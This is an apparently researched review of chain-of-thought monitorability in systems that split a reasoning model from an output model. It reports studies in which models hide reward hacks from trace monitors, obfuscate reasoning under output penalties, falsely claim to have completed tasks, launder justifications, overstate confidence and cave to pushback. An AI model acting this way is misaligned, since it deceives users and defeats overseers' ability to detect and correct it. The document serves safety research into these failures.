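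The results from the other tasks fit this explanation loosely. When the penalty was a text match, the face only had to avoid a particular string, and the combination kept its full reward. When a judge checked for a topic instead, the combination kept about half of the reward in one task and almost none in the other. With so few cases, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

Model size and training length are also plausible causes. Qwen3-4B was the smallest model in the follow-up, and the 40,000-episode run from July suggests that results can still change well after 10,000 episodes, so a face that is bad at discretion early on might learn it later. Another plausible cause is that training both models at once is difficult, because the face has to learn from traces that keep changing as the mind trains.

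Two easy checks would narrow down the cause of the collapse. Researchers could report the task reward and the penalty separately, which would show whether the face gives wrong answers or says things it is penalized for. They could also freeze a mind that writes open traces and continue training only the face. If the reward recovered, the training schedule would be the cause. If it didn't, a face of this size may be unable to use an open trace without incurring the penalty, and the developer would need a larger face or a different penalty. One reader who tried to reproduce the hint task ran short of GPU memory, and asked why the published code included data for fine-tuning a judge when neither the paper nor the rest of the code seemed to use one.

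### How far the results might carry

Drori and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence that training on outputs generally causes spillover. They found it without having to adjust their tasks or penalties, and the detection rate on traces fell whenever the output penalty took effect and the task reward rose. This consistency gives their claim some support, but the results come from three tasks, one family of models and one team. The researchers themselves note that the model could drop the penalised content and still succeed at these tasks. Its traces left out reasoning that it didn't need to write down, or contradicted what it did, and the researchers see no conflict with earlier findings that traces remain informative when a task can't be done without them.

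A commenter on the July note proposed testing that boundary with a puzzle that has several detectors. The final detector would respond only to certain combinations of the others, so a small model would probably have to write out the intermediate steps. If a penalty on outputs left those steps readable, the worry would apply only to tasks as easy as copying a number from a file, but it would be much greater if the model began to encode the steps. Marks and colleagues agreed that their own runs show no such encoding.

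The other open question is how spillover varies with model size. In the discussion of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a commenter asked for runs with models of different sizes, and for runs with a prompt stating that admissions may reduce reward in the final output but not in the trace. The commenter expected less spillover in models that distinguish sharply between the two kinds of text, and Korbak likewise expected it to decrease with size and with more reasoning training. The follow-up used larger models than the July note, but it used a different task for each size, so its results can't show a trend. If spillover through shared weights is weak in a flagship model, separating the weights is less useful, because it requires a second model to fix a small problem.

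Drori and colleagues asked developers of frontier models to run such tests. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger trial of the two-model design or independently replicated the existing ones. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite a finding by Hadida and colleagues that obfuscation learned from output supervision can carry over to tasks the model never trained on. That finding weakens one of Shah's objections, that a model trained on a single task may have learned only a trick specific to that task.

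Anwar and colleagues themselves try to repair traces within a single model. Their extra stage of training rewards traces that help predict the output. For each prompt they sample several traces with their outputs, and each trace earns

[ log p(output | prompt, its own trace) − log of the average of p(output | prompt, trace) over all the sampled traces ] / length of the output

The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the other traces. This reward trains only the trace's tokens. A second term discourages changes in how outputs follow from traces, and it trains only the output's tokens. Like reward targeting, the method gives the trace and the output different objectives, but both objectives still change the same weights.

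The repair worked on a model far larger than any in the two-model experiments. Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on invented documents until it denied product defects to customers and hid its reasons for doing so. At that point, a monitor reading the traces caught 39.5% of the deceptive answers. After the repair, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of attempts at defect cases, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining deceptive answers. But documents about monitoring, rather than an output penalty, had trained the model to hide its reasons, and the researchers caution that nobody has yet shown that the gains hold for monitoring failures that arise on their own in stronger agents.

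The method may also be a poor fit for the leaked-answer example. If the professor's remark makes the model answer B with a probability of 0.99 after every trace, a trace that mentions the remark predicts the letter no better than one that doesn't. Both terms in the bracket are log 0.99, so the reward for openness is zero. If the output included an explanation after the letter, the traces could differ somewhat in how well they predict it, but the penalty trains the output to leave the professor out of that explanation.

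Models can also learn to hide their reasoning without an output penalty. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports obfuscated traces on two tasks under task reward alone, and a reasoning model still receives task reward after separation and targeting.

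## Misbehaviour that the reasoning trace does not record

Separation and targeting leave the task reward in place, and it trains both the reasoner and the output model. A developer has to write that reward or leave the scoring to a judging model, and on a complex task it is hard to reward only the desired behaviour. If the reward also reinforces other behaviour, the system learns that too, and the trace may not record it.

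### Training on a faulty task reward

In October 2026 Yan and Hewitt tested this by writing two rewards for each of three tasks. The true reward favoured doing what the prompt asked, and the faulty reward favoured behaviour that contradicted it. They trained one copy of each of three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano) on the true reward and another on the faulty one, using the same prompts. Neither reward depended on the trace or penalised an output for admitting anything. Each model wrote both the trace and the output, so anything the study implies about a split system is an inference.

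In the length task, the prompt sets a word limit, and the faulty reward is given only to answers that exceed it. In the judging task, the model scores two responses to the same question, one labelled as Gemini's and the other as Claude's. People had rated the two equally good. The true reward is highest for an even split, and the faulty one is highest for giving Gemini 0.9. In the coding task, each problem has ten tests. The true reward is given for passing all ten. The faulty one is given for passing at least one and failing at least one, so a correct program does not receive it.

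By the end of training, the models trained on the faulty reward hacked in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the models trained on the true reward. The 5% comes entirely from coding, where an honest attempt that fails one test looks the same as a hack. A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the instruction, the prompt and the trace, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged 18% of the hacks.

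The traces show why the monitor missed so many cases. In the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times that length. In the judging task, they rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. In some runs of the coding task, the traces contained a draft of the program, which the monitor could check for errors. In others, they had shrunk to phrases such as "Output code".

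A stronger monitor helped only a little. Yan and Hewitt scored each monitor by multiplying the share of faulty-reward models' traces that it flagged by the share of true-reward models' traces that it did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss 0.25. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.05 and the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.17, both below a coin toss because they rarely flagged anything. On the judging task, the stronger monitor did hardly any better than the weaker one.

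In the leaked-answer example, a monitor can look for the professor's remark in the prompt and then check whether the trace mentions it. These prompts contain no such remark, and the fault lies in the reward, which the monitor has no access to. The contradiction between prompt and reward doesn't explain the monitor's failure, because a stricter version of the score stayed about as low (0.19 instead of 0.21) when the researchers removed the word limit from the prompts in the length task.

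The set-up was harsh because the faulty reward applied to every training attempt. A commercial developer would more likely have a few faulty environments among many sound ones. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale of the company's leading models. The two results are compatible, because a model could learn a hack that its reasoning trace does not record in the few environments that reward it, without much change in average monitorability across many kinds of task.

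### Putting the reward into the prompt

The traces mostly discussed what was in the prompt, so Yan and Hewitt tried adding a description of the reward to it. Their method for producing the description did not require anyone to know in advance what was wrong with the reward. During the first training run, they stored outputs and scores for 50 held-out prompts. Another language model then read outputs for the five prompts where the scores varied most and wrote eight short guesses at what gets a high reward. The researchers added each guess to the prompts of the original, untrained model and kept the one that raised its score most.

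They then train again from the original model, adding the description to the prompt in half of the attempts. The update treats every attempt as a response to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to bring up the reward without being told about it. Leaving the description out of the other half matters because, when every prompt included it, the model discussed the reward in nearly every trace, whether the attempt scored well or badly, and training had no basis for favouring the discussion.

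The monitor's average detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The overall score rose by 0.42, to 0.59. The stricter version, which counts it as an error when the monitor flags an attempt in which a faulty-reward model did not hack, rose by 0.24, to 0.37. Traces from the coding task now contained sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution".

The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, because the method makes a hack visible without discouraging it. The method also caused false alarms in the judging task, where the monitor flagged models trained on the true reward. These models' description called for a near tie "regardless of response quality". The flags were understandable, because every pair in that task was a tie by design, so a model could earn even the true reward without reading the responses.

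The description may be more useful to a developer than the second training run. For one coding model, the description was that the reward was "effectively inverted relative to the stated intent". A developer who read that would presumably fix the reward and would then not need a model that reports its bugs.

### What an untrained model does with these traces

Yan and Hewitt also ran a test that resembles a split system more closely than anything else in their study. They took traces from the models trained on the faulty reward and gave them to the original model, which had trained on neither reward and now acted as the output model. If the original model hacks at a high rate, the trace was enough to cause the hack. Otherwise, the hack depended on how training had changed the writing of the output.

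The table gives hack rates, as ranges over the three models.

| Task | Trained model writes the output | Untrained model writes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Judging | 0.93–1.00 | 0.75–0.93 |
| Coding | 0.59–0.67 | 0.26–0.36 |

The researchers had set each length limit so that about nine in ten of the original model's answers would fall below it, yet traces that a monitor mostly did not flag pushed the same model over the limit in most attempts. These traces listed many topics to cover, and an answer that covers them all is long. In the judging task, the traces often ended with the two scores, which the untrained model copied. A monitor doesn't have the human ratings, which were equal for the two responses, so a lopsided score with no mention of Gemini gives it little evidence of bias.

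In coding, the hack rate fell by about half. Some of the remaining cases must be ordinary failures, because even the models trained on the true reward were classed as hacking in 11–15% of attempts. Much of the hacking therefore came from how the trained model wrote the program. The untrained model received either a phrase too short to guide it or a draft that it replaced with its own solution.

This may be a reason to leave the output model untrained, at least for coding. The reasoner could then earn the faulty coding reward only by writing something that made the output model produce a bug, and explicit instructions seem to work best for that. When the untrained model received traces from the runs with reward descriptions, its hack rate in coding was 0.49–0.67. It would not have helped with length or judging, where the reasoner's text carried the hack and the monitor still missed most of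 it. The traces also came from models trained as a single system, and a reasoner trained alongside a fixed output model might learn to write differently.

### When the output model learns the hack itself

The output model reads the prompt and trains on the task reward, so it can learn a hack on its own, and the reasoner's trace will contain no sign of it.

Suppose, in the leaked-answer example, that the reasoner sometimes ignores the professor's remark, works through the question and concludes C. The output model can repeat C or copy B from the remark, and the reward pays for B. Let h be the probability that the output model copies the remark whatever the trace contains, and r the probability that the reasoner openly uses the remark and concludes B. If the output model doesn't copy, it repeats the trace's conclusion. The expected task reward is h + (1 − h) × r, and the two gradients are

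output model's logit for copying: h × (1 − h) × (1 − r)

reasoner's logit for using the remark: r × (1 − r) × (1 − h)

With illustrative starting values of h = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the output model's gradient is 0.225 and the reasoner's is 0.045, so the output model learns to copy five times as fast. By the time h reaches 0.9, the reasoner's gradient has dropped to about 0.01. The reasoner then has almost nothing to gain from the remark, so it goes on reasoning honestly, and the monitor sees only honest traces while the system answers B.

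If the starting values were reversed, the reasoner would learn the hack first and the trace would record it. Once either model learns the hack, most of the reward the other could gain by learning it is gone. Reward targeting doesn't change this, because both gradients come from the task reward. Nobody appears to have looked for this effect in a system with two sets of weights. The coding result makes it plausible, because much of the hack lay outside the trace even in a single model.

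One remedy is to withhold the task reward from the output model and train it only to present the trace's conclusion acceptably. This is reward targeting in reverse, and it means only the reasoner can learn the hack. But the output model would get no practice in turning a trace into a working program, so performance would suffer on tasks where the last step is difficult.

Another remedy is to show the monitor the output as well. The monitor should then catch a mismatch, such as a trace that concludes C followed by the answer B. Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally do best when they see everything the model writes. They also report a few cases from OpenAI's training runs in which the monitor was fooled by text in the final response that seemed designed to fool a reward model. An output model that specialises in pleasing raters might write more such text. If the whole trace is "Output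 code", the monitor has nothing to compare the output with.

### Whether hard tasks force the reasoning into text

A defender of monitoring can reply that these hacks are easy and that dangerous misbehaviour is hard. On this view, to sabotage a project unnoticed, a model has to plan, and a long enough plan must pass through the trace. Korbak and colleagues, who make the underlying argument, caution that only some of the reasoning on a hard task has to appear in the trace, so the incriminating part could still be missing. They also leave open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

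The evidence supports the reply for complicated misbehaviour but counts against it for simple misbehaviour. Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI models and others in a range of environments and found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. In environments where a model's actions reveal whether it misbehaved, such as those that prompt it to sabotage a codebase, the monitor caught most of the misbehaviour, and the misses that the researchers examined seemed to come from wrong labels. The exception was a set of tasks that the model couldn't complete because an image was missing or every tool call failed. The model misbehaved by claiming to have done the task anyway, which takes no working out, and some traces really did contain no sign of this misbehaviour.

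Whether the reasoning trace records misbehaviour depends on how hard the misbehaviour is, and even a hard task can be easy to hack. Yan and Hewitt used coding problems of medium and high difficulty. Solving one may well take written steps, but a model can spoil a solution by writing one wrong comparison.

Models can also do more and more without writing anything down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) measures the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without a trace, and finds that it has doubled roughly every year. Gould, Ward and colleagues describe the test material as more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, code and strategic reasoning. A hack that needs a written plan today may not need one in a few years. A model could in principle also give the words in its trace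 meanings that people can't decode, although its early training on human text makes this less likely.

Redwood Research has proposed a way to calculate the limit from a model's architecture. The measure is the longest chain of elementary operations that a system can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. For a standard transformer it is roughly

number of layers × (4 × log₂ of the width + log₂ of the context length + 17)

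with each logarithm rounded up. Writing a longer trace doesn't increase this depth, because every token brings the computation back to text. For the same reason, a system of several models that communicate in text is only as deep as its deepest member, so separating the output model adds no hidden depth.

A weaker output model has less room for a hack of its own because it has less depth. Suppose the reasoner has 60 layers and a width of 8,192, the output model has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, and both have a context of 131,072 tokens. Their depths are 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160 and 24 × (44 + 17 + 17) = 1,872. The output model writes no trace, so any scheme it has must either fit within a little over a third of the reasoner's depth or appear in the output itself. A small model has also learned fewer tricks, which depth doesn't measure.

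The protection covers only hacks that need planning. Even a small output model can run over a word limit, favour a label or copy a letter from the prompt. It can also use finished work from the trace. If the reasoner has written a correct program, the output model has to change only one line to earn the faulty coding reward.

Developers may also adopt architectures in which a model passes internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. This multiplies the depth of computation the model can do outside the trace by the number of such steps. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, and that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture, though the cause is unclear. A model with this design could do much of its reasoning outside the trace even on hard tasks, and having a second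 model write the answer would not add that reasoning to the trace.

### Traces graded by mistake

A developer can also directly train a model to leave misbehaviour out of its trace by letting a grader read the trace. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally given language models that scored attempts during reinforcement learning access to the traces of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the error after building a system to detect it and scanning earlier training runs.

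OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had substantial effects. According to Redwood Research's review, the evidence is that graders with access to the trace gave much the same scores as graders without it, and that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

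Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too narrow for either measurement to detect. Two graders that can't see the trace might disagree in 3% of cases because their prompts differ, so the comparison couldn't reveal a grader that the trace swayed 1% of the time. A model could also stop mentioning one rare thing in its traces, such as a goal its developer would object to, while the traces stayed otherwise informative. The reviewer thought this plausible but unlikely, putting the probability at perhaps 3%.

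Guan and colleagues showed experimentally that such a narrow loss of monitorability can happen. When they deliberately penalised a model for discussing three topics in its traces, monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations, so an average over all 13 would barely have changed.

An arithmetic error weakens the reviewer's argument about scale. In the review's example, 1.5% of all attempts are affected, and the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those. That is 1.5 in 100,000 of all attempts, but the review gives 1.5 in 10,000. The review argues that even this small fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the training in almost any published experiment on the subject. The correct fraction is ten times smaller, which makes this less likely, though only OpenAI knows the size of its training runs.

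Even in the bad case, the reviewer expects the trace to reveal a damaging action while the model is planning it. The developer would mainly lose early evidence that the model has unintended goals, and later models trained on its outputs could also learn to leave this evidence out of their traces.

Anthropic's accidents were larger. The error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research, and a separate error had earlier exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's. Redwood suspects that many teams were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests having someone read 100 random examples of what the graders receive. By simple probability, that check would almost certainly catch an error that affects 8% of examples, but the chance falls to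 about 78% for an error that affects 1.5% and about 1% for one that affects 0.01%.

Using two models doesn't prevent this error, because the reasoner still learns from any score that depends on its trace. Reward targeting doesn't help either if that grader supplies the task reward.

The split could even make it easier to show the grader the trace by mistake. In a single model, the trace sits in a marked section of the model's own text, which a developer can write a tool to remove before grading. In a split system, the trace is part of the output model's input, next to the user's prompt. A grader that receives the output model's full input and answer will also receive the trace, and a tool that looks for the output model's own reasoning will find nothing to remove.

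Redwood Research suggests another check that would work at scale, in which the developer alters the trace in a sample of attempts, leaves everything else unchanged and sees whether the score changes. In a split system, the developer has to keep the original output, because if the output model writes a new answer from the altered trace, the score may change even though no grader has read the trace.

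## When the output model misrepresents the reasoner

Even when a reasoner writes a complete, readable trace, the output model can give the user a false account of it. Users of a split system see only what the output model writes, and training rewards that model for answers people like. Nobody appears to have measured how often an output model misrepresents the reasoner it was trained with. The evidence comes from single models that write both the reasoning and the answer, from models that read reasoning they did not write, and from one small experiment in which one model rewrote another's solutions.

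### Four kinds of misreport

In the leaked-answer example, suppose the reasoner can't decide between B and C. In its trace, it notes that the professor's remark favours B, settles on B and gives B a 60% chance of being right. The output model can misreport this trace in four ways.

| Error | What the output model might write |
|---|---|
| Omitting a reason | "Probably B." |
| Overstating confidence | "Your professor is right, the answer is definitely B." |
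| Changing the conclusion | "The answer is C." |
| Laundering | "Probably B, because it follows from the definition in the question." |

Laundering is a common name for giving a respectable justification for a conclusion the system reached another way. Here, the argument from the definition does not appear in the trace.

Omitting a reason increases the output model's reward whenever mentioning it would lower the score. In the example, the output penalty has this effect, and even without a penalty a rater may think less of an answer that relies on a tip. Changing the conclusion to C increases the reward when the rater, or the user whose approval the reward model predicts, already believes C. Laundering increases it when raters want an explanation but dislike the true one. An invented argument avoids the penalty just as a bare "B" would, but it looks more helpful.

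Whether overstating confidence improves an answer's rating depends on how often raters notice mistakes. Suppose a rater gives a confident answer 1, or 0 if they notice it is wrong, and gives a hedged answer 0.8 whether or not it is right. If B has a 60% chance of being right and the rater notices an error with probability d, the confident answer scores 1 − 0.4 × d on average, which is higher than 0.8 whenever d is below 0.5. At d = 0.3, it averages 0.88. Raters notice fewer errors on hard questions, so overstatement raises ratings most on the questions where users most need the warning.

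An output model can misrepresent the reasoner without intending to deceive anyone. Training reinforces wording that scores well, whatever the reason for the score. Language models also learn from many worked solutions in which "the answer is B because" is followed by an argument about the subject. An output model can produce such an argument just by continuing the pattern, even if the reasoner chose B for a different reason. Kokotajlo seems to have expected something like this. abramdemski writes in *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* that the original proposal assumed training incentives would lead the output model to do at least some censoring or mild deception.

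### How often answers leave out what the trace contains

The largest count of omissions comes from single models that write both the reasoning trace and the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, a note about an earlier answer or an answer key obtained without permission. Young kept the 10,506 responses in which the model chose the hinted wrong option, then searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

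| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the hint appeared only in the trace. That share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. This wide range suggests that omission depends on how developers train a model and isn't an inevitable result of writing both a trace and an answer. Young suspects that rewards based only on the final answer cause the omission, but didn't test this hypothesis.

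Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. Models disclosed the professor hint most often, with 58.8% of the relevant responses mentioning it in both texts. The leaked-answer example therefore uses the kind of hint that models are most likely to disclose, at least when no penalty has trained them not to. The rate of trace-only mentions was 62.7% for improperly obtained information and 72.2% for a hint about an earlier answer. The impropriety of the source can't fully explain these omissions, since there is nothing improper about an earlier answer.

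Young read more than 60 of the responses closely. The models that omitted most usually wrote a long trace and then answered with a single letter. In one trace, the model recognised that the evidence favoured A, deferred to the answer key and settled on C, but its whole answer was "C". Step-3.5-Flash once attributed its choice to "the given information", a euphemism for an answer key that the prompt said came from unauthorised access. Young calls this "laundered attribution" and uses "confabulated justification" for what the table above calls laundering. DeepSeek-R1 gave a confabulated justification on a question about diabetes and catheters. In its trace it gave a medical reason for option B, but in its answer it defended the hinted option D by arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form a crust. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the lowest omission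 rates of the 12 models, so laundering can occur even in a model that omits relatively little.

The percentages depend heavily on keyword matching. A search for "professor" misses "the person who asked seems knowledgeable". Keyword matching can also find admissions that aren't there, because the word lists include ordinary terms such as "pattern", "sequence" and "source". A trace about a DNA sequence would count as mentioning a visual pattern. Accidental matches probably inflate the trace-only figure, because traces in the study typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, while many answers were a single letter. Young regards the net effect of better detection as uncertain. The study also counts a model as having followed the hint even if it would have picked the hinted option anyway. About 6.5% of responses hit a length limit that may have cut off an admission. Young puts the effect on the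 overall rate at no more than about 3 points, but the limit affected 27% of the responses from Step-3.5-Flash, the model with the highest rate.

The 55.4% figure also needs a statistical caveat. If mentions in traces and answers were unrelated, 59% of responses would mention the hint only in the trace, because most traces mention it and most answers don't. The observed figure is slightly lower. The 0.5% figure is stronger evidence. Almost 99% of the answers that mentioned the hint came with a trace that mentioned it too, so a monitor that reads traces would miss very few of the mentions that one reading answers would catch.

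### When the answer contradicts the trace

An answer can also contradict the conclusion of its own trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then pushed back eight times without offering new evidence. Some rounds expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), some appealed to experts or general opinion, and some suggested a wrong answer. For each round, Qwen3-32B, also one of the tested models, extracted the option that the trace concluded with. It saw only the trace, not the question, so it couldn't substitute its own solution.

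When Qwen3-32B first gave up a correct answer, its trace still reached the correct option in 50.7% of cases on general-knowledge questions and 50.0% on a harder set with up to ten options. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?", and the trace again concluded that the answer was C, but the model answered D. Because Qwen3-32B had judged its own traces, the researchers also had GPT-4o check a sample of these mismatches. GPT-4o confirmed 86% of the labels, contradicted 1%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

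With the reasoning mode switched off, the share of first switches with a correct chain fell to 12.8% and 14.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap. But reasoning also made the model far less likely to switch to a wrong answer. On the general-knowledge questions, it did so in 12.0% of cases with reasoning and 30.1% without. Multiplying the rates gives first-switch mismatches in roughly 6% of cases with reasoning and 4% without. Most users would consider the large drop in switches to wrong answers worth the slight rise in mismatches.

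In 84% of the mismatches, the model's probabilities just after the trace favoured the correct letter, so the change seems to happen while the model writes the answer. A split system gives that step to a second model, which reads the user's objections in the prompt along with the trace. If the second model was trained mainly to please raters, it may yield to those objections more readily than the reasoner does, especially when reward targeting has kept the raters' approval out of the reasoner's training. The split would then widen the gap between the trace and the answer, though the monitor could still find the correct conclusion in the trace.

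### Acting on reasoning from elsewhere

In both of those studies the model departed from a trace it had written itself, whereas an output model works from another model's trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation by inserting sentences into models' traces. The researchers used 50 requests for lists in which models almost always include a particular entry, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted an instruction to avoid that entry, along with a reason. In the extreme version the reason was hatred of humans, and in the mild version it was, for instance, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. They then asked the model why the entry was missing and had a judging model check whether the reply admitted the inserted reason.

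| Model | Entry still listed, extreme / mild | Reason admitted, extreme / mild |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Without the insertion, all three models listed the expected entry more than 99% of the time, so the inserted reasoning changed the answers. Hao and colleagues report an overall non-disclosure rate above 90% for the extreme reasons. The models rarely refused to explain their answers and instead invented criteria, such as representing a range of fields.

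The figures for mild reasons may understate how often models admit the influence. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the entry was missing, yet they report follow-ups for all 30,000 altered attempts. If they did ask every time, some models had to explain the absence of an entry they had listed. If we count only the lists that changed, DeepSeek-R1's admission rate could be as high as 63% for mild reasons and 7% for extreme ones. The result for extreme reasons holds after this correction, but the claim that models conceal mild influences would be much weaker.

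Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during the invented explanations correlated with directions that other researchers associate with sycophancy and dishonesty. The highest correlation among the 50 entries was 0.56, for sycophancy. Such a correlation can't establish that the model means to deceive.

This setup resembles a split system in that a model receives reasoning it did not produce, follows it, and then explains itself to someone who can't see it. The resemblance is weaker in how the model interprets that reasoning. A case study with DeepSeek-R1 placed the same extreme instruction, to leave Abraham Lincoln out of a list of presidents, in three places. When the instruction was in the user's message, the model treated it as the user's wish and later said so. When it was in the system prompt, the model described it as part of "the assistant's think section"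 and invented an explanation. When it was in the model's own trace, the model adopted it as its own decision and again invented an explanation. An output model receives the trace as input, and a developer can label it as another model's work. The case study tested only one question on one model, so it can't show whether the label would make the output model more candid, and the system-prompt result isn't encouraging.

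The sample conversations also contained a system prompt telling the model that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. A model could reasonably take this as an instruction not to reveal its reasoning. The developer of a split system can instead instruct the output model to reveal the reasoning.

Separating the reasoner from the output model could also help a monitor catch dishonest follow-up answers. The models in this experiment reasoned again before answering the follow-up question, and in one sample the model used the new trace to plan a cover story and wrote that the real motive had to stay hidden. In a split system, the reasoner would handle the follow-up first, so a plan like this would appear in text that the monitor reads. abramdemski makes the general point that a developer can detect a dishonest answer if the trace beside it is honest. This won't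 always happen, but it is better than having no way to detect lies.

### When the output model repeats a bad trace

An output model can also fail by repeating a mistaken or misleading trace as its own view. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the traces where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. After Anthropic trained a model to exploit wrong hints, its traces often contained a made-up argument for the wrong option. Even a perfect summary of such a trace would give the user a false account of why the reasoning model chose its answer.

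Larger models seem to read a supplied trace more critically. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with every step correct but a wrong answer on the last line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer between 63% and 100% of the time. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1%. The small models relied almost entirely on the last line. When Garcia corrupted the final third of a solution, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points if that third contained an explicit answer, but by only 4 points if Garcia had first removed the answer line.

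A small output model is less able to work out a hack of its own, as the depth calculation showed, and one view in abramdemski's discussion was that a model as modest as Claude 3.5 Sonnet might suffice. Models of that class are much larger than the ones that failed Garcia's test. A developer who chose a much smaller model, with a few billion parameters, might get one that repeats whatever the trace ends with. A larger output model might spot the bad last line and silently give the right answer. The user would benefit, but the system would have changed the reasoner's conclusion, and a monitor can't easily tell a helpful correction from a harmful one. The output model could avoid this by reporting the disagreement or returning the problem to the reasoner.

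Garcia's models only had to read off an answer, while Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether 15 open-weight models could carry on from a disturbed trace. They took questions that every model could reliably solve, cut each model's trace short and inserted part of its reasoning about a different question. The models recovered and solved the original question 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. General ability didn't predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best mathematics scores but recovered in only 33.4% of cases, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered in 98.4%. Ordinary benchmarks would therefore be a poor way to pick an output model that can recover from a bad trace.

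Li and Goyal also gave weaker models the beginning of a correct trace from a stronger model, on problems the weaker models could almost never solve. On the math problems the models had in common, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. Some did better in coding, but mostly because the partial trace already contained the answer. A weaker output model probably can't finish a strong reasoner's incomplete work, so the reasoner has to reach a conclusion before handing over. These models were continuing the reasoning, which an output model normally doesn't do, and most reasoners wouldn't make an error as odd as abruptly changing the subject. One of the training findings may still apply to output models. Models trained on a teacher's traces inherited the teacher's difficulty in recovering, even when every training trace was correct. An output model distilled from its own reasoner might likewise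 inherit the reasoner's weaknesses.

The closest thing to a trained output model is the translator in Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They trained a solver, based on Llama-2-7B, to answer mathematics problems correctly. They then froze it and trained the translator, based on the same model, to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model, the verifier, could check them. They adapted the training game from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). In half of the attempts, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and present it convincingly. In the other half, the translator has a "sneaky" role: it is told the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both sets.

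The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test problems. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, so the translator passed on almost every mistake in a tidier form. Kim and Lee designed the translator to preserve answers. To discourage it from overselling wrong ones, they reduced its reward when the solver was wrong and the verifier rated the rewrite as unusually convincing. That safeguard requires known correct answers during training, which a developer won't have for most questions people ask a chatbot.

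Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, regardless of the reasons it includes. If their solver had answered B because of the professor's remark, a translator that replaced the remark with a derivation of B would still have counted as faithful, and the verifier would have rewarded it for being convincing. In principle, the finished game protects users against wrong answers, because the ideal verifier accepts no argument for one, but it doesn't protect them against a false account of how the solver reached a right answer.

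### Comparing the output with the trace

A third model, the checker, can compare the trace with the output and flag differences. A changed conclusion is the easiest to flag. Overstated confidence is harder, because a trace may go back and forth for pages before reaching a conclusion. To detect laundering, the checker has to decide whether an argument in the output corresponds to anything in the trace. A developer could test for laundering by replacing the professor's remark, in both the prompt and the trace, with some unrelated reason for choosing B. If the output model still writes the same explanation, it isn't coming from the trace.

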